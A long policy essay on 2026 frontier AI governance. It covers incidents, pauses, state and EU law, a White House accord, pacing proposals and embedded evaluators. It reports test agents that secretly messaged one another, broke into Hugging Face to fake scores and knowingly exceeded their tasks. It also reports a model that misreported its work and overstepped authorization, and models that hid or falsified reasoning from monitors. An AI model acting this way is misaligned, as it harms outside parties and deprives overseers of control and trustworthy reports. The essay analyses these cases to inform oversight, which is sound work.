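The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI later invited three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one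 another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fake a success. Some recognized that this went beyond their task but took part anyway.

At most about 6% of the agents used the message board, but well over half of those joined the attack. A developer that tests agents one at a time could easily miss a problem that appears only when a few of them, out of tens of thousands, communicate.

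The researchers had only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could redact their report. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. They took no payment, but they admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They still stand by their conclusions.

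An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company ran the test without the protections it used in its public products. In later experiments, the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. OpenAI also did not run its monitoring software on the test. The version OpenAI had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

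Some of this was avoidable. A company that wants to measure a model's hacking skill has to let it hack, but can still monitor it while it does. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the first security alert in July did not know about the message board.

### The pauses in August

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model most responsible. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

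OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Work on products for customers continued throughout.

Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. The Straits Times reports that both companies briefly paused work on new systems. But Anthropic publicly argued in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic stopped some tests but kept training its main models.

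OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. It announced this on August 7. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed one of its own models over hacking. OpenAI made the decision itself and then told the White House.

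Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company still thought it could release the model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems when a hard task tempted it to | 56% | 0% |

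The second test left out the protections that OpenAI uses in its products. Astra did much better on both tests, but even with a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer if each attempt were independent. OpenAI therefore also relied on filters and monitoring, and it reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for approved testers. It launched Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got it first and that paying customers were due to follow within days.

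### Warnings and launches in September

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years building models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing toward AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that senior people in the industry sound calmer in the press than in private. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

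OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown a few days earlier. The company published his warning the same weekend as an account of how its agents were speeding up its research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Amodei, Altman and Musk then asked for slower development too. President Trump dismissed such warnings as hoaxes.

On September 22 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and within hours OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three were cheaper models that did not go far beyond what the two companies already sold, and a company can sincerely want to slow the most advanced work while selling models like these. But the launches came in a week that weakened confidence in testing. Anthropic admitted that Opus 5.5 often suspected it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust. OpenAI was dealing with the agent that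 had reached an outside chatbot. Its second pause covered testing as well as training, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, but not launches.

Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV, and the main American developers launched or updated at least 10 to 12. These counts are a poor measure of progress because they mix major systems with minor variants, but they are decent evidence that developers were not waiting for one another.

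### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. In tests the model sometimes misreported what it had done, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Explaining the decision to The Wall Street Journal, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

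The difficulty Jain described is real, because users dislike a model that gives up early or takes shortcuts, but training a model to persist can also teach it to ignore limits. GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at writing and at handling complicated jobs alone, according to Digital Trends, and OpenAI temporarily gave up those improvements. The company kept the base model for later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so it probably lost the work from the final stages of training but not from the most expensive stage.

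GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, somewhere between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out.

### November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November as well, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On November 19 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The new shareholders will probably make it harder to delay a model for long, because Anthropic will have to explain the lost income to them. Its employees can also see each day how a delay affects their savings.

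Five days later, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. In tests, the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted to stop training new models, while others wanted to keep the best ones inside the companies and sell only products built on them. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

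The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason than others to call a reporter. But Anthropic did not dispute the main point in its reply. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

### Why a withheld model is not contained

Withholding a model from the public protects against misuse by the public, which was the main worry about Mythos Preview. It does much less about a model that misbehaves by itself, because the company still runs the model. The model may also have fewer protections than a product would, and run on computers that hold the company's most valuable secrets. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and also got into Hugging Face.

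Outsiders also can't notice problems in a model that is kept internal. If a public model deletes files or lies about its work, millions of customers will quickly find out. If an internal model does so, only staff can find out, and in May a warning from one team at OpenAI did not reach the people who needed it.

Suppose that the company in the first section's example decides its model is too dangerous to sell. Its researchers still want to use it, which would be worth $0.8 billion to the company in faster progress. Internal use carries half the risk of disaster, so the probability is 0.5% instead of 1%. The company's expected cost is

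0.5% × 5% × $1 trillion = $0.25 billion

The company therefore uses the model, even though the expected harm to society is $5 billion. If it decides not to sell the model, *G* no longer includes income from customers but still includes the internal benefit, which may be enough to satisfy the release condition.

### What agents are worth to their developer

OpenAI published figures on this benefit in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on November 18. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* sets out the estimated share of research tasks that agents finished without help:

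| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The benefit grows faster than the success rate. If a researcher needs half an hour to explain a three-hour task to an agent and check the result, and a failed attempt is useless, then an agent with a 23% success rate saves 41 minutes on average, for a net gain of 11. At 46% it saves 83 minutes, for a net gain of 53. The net gain is almost five times as large, so a company that was indifferent to keeping its agents in March would have been very reluctant to lose them by October.

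In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. The top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth, so the average must have been above $3,200. If customers would have bought the same computing power at those prices, OpenAI was giving up more than $3,200 in income per researcher every day by using it for its own research.

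The Argentine news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Some of those who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas for it in conversation with Codex. Researchers had credited every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people.

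OpenAI reported these figures about its own products, and it warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Researchers also complained about sloppy work that they had to check closely. Even if the true gain is half as large, it goes to the people who decide whether the model is safe enough to use.

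Companies also have a good reason to use their models internally. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defense against other models, so a company that stopped using its best models might become less safe. That justifies using a model that staff watch closely and give narrow jobs, but not running tens of thousands of agents on a test without using the monitoring the company already had.

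### Caution, publicity or pressure

| Model | Who held it back | How long | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Nine weeks | Filters, which allowed the launch of Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government | A few weeks | Added safeguards; Mythos stayed restricted |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | A few weeks | More tests and official approval |
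| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Under four weeks | Stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | For good | A successor about seven weeks later |

Publicity explains the withholding of Mythos Preview better than it explains the other cases, because calling a product too powerful to sell is very effective advertising. Critics had also accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 for publicity. But Google, a direct competitor, joined Project Glasswing, and it had no reason to help Anthropic exaggerate. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down the warnings.

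A shortage of computing power is another possibility, though if there was one in April, it did not last. Anthropic priced the preview at five times as much as Opus, and a model that expensive may have been hard to supply to everyone. Nine weeks later it launched Fable 5 at only twice the price of Opus, and within three days it described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suggests that OpenAI's August pause was a cover for disappointing finances. The commenter offers no evidence, and a company looking for an excuse to save money probably wouldn't have restarted its largest training run on August 28.

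But OpenAI had selfish reasons to be careful. Several people who had led its safety work had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. This doesn't necessarily make the pause less sincere. If employees leave reckless companies, caution is in a company's own interest, and it may last longer than caution that depends on the chief executive's conscience.

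GPT-6.1 is the hardest case to explain as publicity, since saying that a new model deceives people is bad advertising. Political pressure is a more plausible explanation. The Florida attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) notes that OpenAI also apologized that Monday, September 28, for hacking Australian government websites.

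But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the decision. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions hurts the customer who pays for it, so *s* in the release condition was fairly large. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Carmakers recall such cars, and people don't usually see that as a sacrifice. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will protect its users, but much weaker evidence that it would give up a profitable model to protect people who don't use its products.

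Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra come closer to that harder test, because hacking mostly hurts people who are not customers. Both companies gave up some income and used the time to build safeguards that probably helped. I would call that real restraint, but it was short and affordable, and both companies expected to sell their models eventually. Neither company had to hold back for long while a rival took its customers.

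Outsiders still know little about how the companies reached these decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the tests, and could have launched the model in October if it had judged the results differently.

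## Rules and agreements that would bind every developer, 2025–2026

A developer that holds back a dangerous model alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. If a rule makes every developer wait, each loses much less by waiting. Laws covering the most capable models took effect in Europe in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. By the end of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had called for stricter limits.

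### What a common rule changes

A common rule can lower G, the gain from release, because a company that waits no longer loses business to rivals that don't. It can also add a penalty. If F is the penalty and d is the chance that the authorities catch a violator, the company now gains by releasing only when

G > p × s × H + d × F

In the first section's example, a company gains $2 billion from a release with an expected cost to the company of $0.5 billion. Suppose $1.2 billion of the gain is business it would lose by waiting while its rivals release. If the rivals have to wait too, the gain falls to $0.8 billion. Suppose also that the fine is $1 billion and the company has a 50% chance of being caught.

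| | Gain from release | Expected cost to the company | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| A fine for this company only | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| All agree to wait, with no fine | $0.8 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| All must wait, with a fine | $0.8 billion | $1 billion | No |

With these numbers, the rule needs both parts. Without penalties, each company could gain $0.8 billion by breaking the agreement, partly by taking customers from companies that kept it.

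How well a rule works depends on whether it binds rival developers, whether anyone can stop a release instead of only punishing it afterward, and whether outsiders can check compliance. It also depends on whether the rule covers internal deployment, since a company can keep using a model it has withheld from the public.

### State laws

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish test results with each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

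SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable, because a company that ignores its own framework can be fined. But each company writes its own framework and may weaken it if it publishes its reasons. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law also lets OpenAI keep the clause that allows it to relax safeguards if a rival does.

SB 53 covers internal deployment. Companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks.

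New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028.

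Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes all three as transparency laws. They help outsiders see what a company is doing but don't give any official the power to stop it. The fines are also tiny. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, one two-thousandth of what the company in the example expects to gain. A threshold based on computing power will also miss a dangerous model if better methods let a company train it below that threshold.

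### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $0.9 billion, close to the fine in the example.

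But the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission would usually act after the public already had the model. Withdrawing a model also achieves little once people have downloaded the weights. And most of these duties apply to models on the European market, so they largely do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research in California.

### Early access for the US government

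On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold, and developers of models above it may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft set a 90-day window, and an unsigned version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

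The 30-day review window is a maximum, not a required wait. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as ruling out its use to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

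The government had already been testing models by agreement. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased systems. This experience is useful for a future regulator, but the center had no permanent legal standing and depended on the companies' cooperation.

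Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that took Fable 5 offline. The government can evidently stop a release even without a formal scheme for doing so. With a published procedure, companies would at least know what standard they have to meet, and officials would find it harder to punish a company they dislike. The order also gives agencies a say in who gets early access to a model, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that they could use this against companies in conflict with the administration.

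### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was among those who attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

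The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the rest.

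The commitment to monitor training is valuable because a model can do damage before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Outside assessment would also be new for some companies. But none of the layers specifies when a company must hold a model back, and the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose its own.

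In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards. The text, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A future Congress could therefore start from commitments these companies have already accepted.

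### Liability for harm

The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, thinks existing law already achieves much of what new rules would. He thinks the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason to prevent their models from misbehaving.

Liability has advantages. It applies to every developer within reach of the courts, it doesn't require a regulator to predict what will go wrong, and it covers internal deployment if someone outside the company is harmed. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI even though the model that attacked it was never a product. In the release condition, liability raises s, the company's share of the harm.

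But courts normally act only after the damage is done. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that insurers can't price a catastrophe whose probability comes from a survey of experts. Amodei's November essay argues for both regulation and liability, so that a company that follows the rules can still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone. This seems right, since lawsuits should work well when careless agents delete files or leak data, but badly when a disaster leaves the company bankrupt.

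| Instrument | Does it bind rivals? | Can anyone stop a release? | Can outsiders check compliance? | Does it cover internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Yes, large developers | No | Partly; Illinois audits start in 2028 | Partly |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they sell in the EU | Yes, in the EU and usually afterwards | Yes, the Commission can demand access | Mostly not |
| US early access | Only volunteers | No | Hardly, while the terms are secret | Only as part of tests before release |
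| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | No | Partly, by auditors the company chooses | Probably, since it covers training |
| Liability | Yes, within reach of the courts | Only with a court order | In court, usually after harm | Yes, if outsiders are hurt |

### Tests that could block a release

In June 2026 Amodei proposed treating frontier models like airplanes, which an agency must certify before they can carry passengers. He had thought it was too early for rules this strict, because legislators who didn't know what the dangers would look like might require pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities convinced him that the dangers were now clear enough.

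Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if it found one of those four risks unacceptable, and there would be protections against political favoritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative framework, proposes that federal law override state law only on the specific safety functions the federal law covers.

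OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI described preemption, the replacement of state laws by federal ones, in much more detail than the tests, the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress passed the detailed preemption provisions first, companies would escape state laws before a federal regulator was ready to take over.

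Any such law also has to settle what happens when a test is inconclusive. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that GPT-6 Astra recognized about half of its outside testers' tests as tests. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A law requiring the developer to prove safety, as aircraft makers must, would have blocked the release, while one requiring the government to prove danger would have allowed it. This choice may matter more than the list of risks, and its importance will grow as models get better at recognizing tests.

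### The pacing plan

"Pacing" means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The word spread in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, quotes the letter's request that the government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

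On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now, because AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable group of agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

He also believed that slowing down to gain one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, because by 2026 researchers had plenty of misbehavior to study. He thought the old objection that nobody knows what to do with the extra time was a good one in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in interesting ways.

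His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives an example of the second step. If a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain particular safety certifications before continuing. Companies could also restrict computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

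Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea in some form. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to admit evaluators. None of them named a rate of progress they would accept, so the endorsements committed them to very little. In November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for common limits. Such limits would make it harder for OpenAI to use its own exception, because a rival that kept within them would give it no reason to relax its safeguards.

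### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic started on the first step without waiting for its rivals. Since mid-October, six researchers from the evaluation group METR have had employee-like access to its new models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Evaluators inside a company can read internal records and talk to staff, so they could notice a disabled filter or an unusual training run that outsiders would not hear about.

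Amodei compares invited evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are required by law and backed by the threat of huge fines. The evaluators remind him more of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth of that, $80,000, would sit next to people with the same skills who earned the full salary, and many would eventually apply for those jobs. If Anthropic's funders paid them the full amount, they would have a reason to keep those funders happy.

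METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Earning $200 million a year from Anthropic gives Accenture a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

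METR's first study from inside Anthropic found that, as of October, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding alarmed many safety researchers. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some skeptics complained that the public report lacked rigor, partly because Anthropic had removed so much of the data.

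The study is useful, but it is weak evidence that the evaluators are independent. Faster progress frightens safety researchers, but it also attracts investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. A report that Anthropic had broken one of its own rules would be stronger evidence of independence.

A law could solve most of these problems by having a public agency pay the evaluators and decide when they leave, letting them report to that agency without the company's edits, and barring them from taking a job at the company for a few years. Amodei's November proposal would make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of Karpf's objection. Until something like it passes, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

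### The five principles

On November 30 Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) explains each of them:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess internal training and use as well as public releases, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed testers check for national security risks |
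| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A new frontier model may not help improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | A qualified agency can stop the training or use of a very capable model that fails safety standards |

The plan does better on the four questions than any rule now in force in the United States. It would bind every frontier developer in the country, give an agency the power to stop a model, put evaluators in a position to check, and cover internal deployment. Covering internal deployment improves on his June proposal, which would have blocked releases but dealt much less with what companies do with models they don't release.

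Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future ones, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. No incident triggered the training delay, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Going public had therefore not made caution impossible, but Anthropic had the top-ranked model at the time, and a company that is ahead can more easily accept a six-week delay.

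### What a speed limit would slow

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement, each generation faster than the one before. The wait limits how many times a year this can happen.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round made research 1.5 times as fast, and that training a new model took no time at all:

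| Waiting period | Most rounds in a year | Speed of research after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 38,000 times as fast |
| 60 days | 6 | About 11 times as fast |
| 90 days | 4 | About 5 times as fast |

Training now takes months, so a 14-day wait would matter little to Anthropic unless the rounds became much shorter. The longer waits would prevent the most extreme outcome, but research that became five or 11 times as fast within a year would still be extraordinary. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly argues that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

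The limit also has loopholes. During the wait, the previous model could keep working on the model that would follow its successor, and a company could present a capability project as safety work. The company could also release many small updates and claim that none of them advanced the frontier.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself in *Iron Makes Iron*, worries that a general fear of using AI to improve AI could lead to bans that hold back medicine and economic growth. People in the field have long used AI this way. He would support laws against handing control of AI development to AI with little practical human oversight. The waiting period is compatible with most of his position, since people could still use older models for research in the meantime.

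### Counting missiles and checking self-improvement

Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Each side could count the other's missile launchers from space, but nobody can detect AI self-improvement that way. Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

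Sinha's better precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because countries couldn't reliably detect underground tests from a distance. For AI, banning only what can be checked would probably mean limits on chips and large data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. But progress also depends on training methods, and a country that found better ones could still advance quickly within such a limit. Amodei himself accepts that companies may be able to game limits on inputs.

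Even people inside a company would find it hard to measure how fast its models are improving. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. A model can improve a lot at programming and hardly at all at biology, so a developer that wanted to look slow could choose tests that show little improvement.

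A waiting period is easier to check than a rate. An evaluator with access to a company's computers could look up whether a new model ran any research jobs in its first 60 days. The evaluator would still have to judge which jobs counted as safety work, but that is a much narrower problem than measuring a rate. Because checking requires this access, embedded evaluators are very important to the plan. For the same reason, the plan is much stronger within the United States than between the United States and China, since neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read its leading companies' records.

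### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output, like a deal between oil companies to pump less. Holland & Knight, a law firm, explains that courts may treat such a deal as illegal in itself, in which case a safety argument is unlikely to succeed as a defense. Under the "rule of reason", a court would instead weigh the deal's benefits against its damage to competition.

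In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. A society of engineers had argued that its members should refuse to compete on price because competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work.

Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view a promise to slow down together much less favorably than a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is legally safer, but it doesn't commit the companies to slowing down.

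Amodei therefore wants the government to mediate or to waive the antitrust rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. Their suspicion is reasonable, because competitors who are legally allowed to agree to delay products could also use the delay to keep prices high, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the motive was safety or profit.

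Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement but hardly any obstacle to legislation. If Congress made every developer wait 60 days, the companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need to agree on anything among themselves. Current law already lets them admit evaluators, delay their own models and publish safety research. The November plan relies mainly on legislation, so an antitrust waiver matters much less than it seemed to in September.

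### Trump, China and Britain

Trump rejected the September proposal within days. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. A rule that makes everyone wait needn't bankrupt anyone, because no company would lose customers to a rival that ignored it. His point about winning is harder to answer, because if the winner takes everything, slowing down for safety is worthwhile only if the United States is far enough ahead or China slows down too.

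Chinese critics saw the same plan as an attack on China. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation has some basis, since Amodei also wants export controls to keep China behind. Beijing has little incentive to help with such a plan, despite having good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. In September, however, the two governments moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

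On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI. In the announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is a major advantage over an agreement among democracies. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions, so the compact would restrain developers only if member states turned it into law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, but that order risks leaving each country waiting for the others.

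### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. The American Conservative applies this argument to Amodei's proposals, which it says would create a cartel. Anthropic can afford lawyers and auditors, while a startup may not be able to. A check that every new model must pass could also keep companies in the same competitive order as when the rule began.

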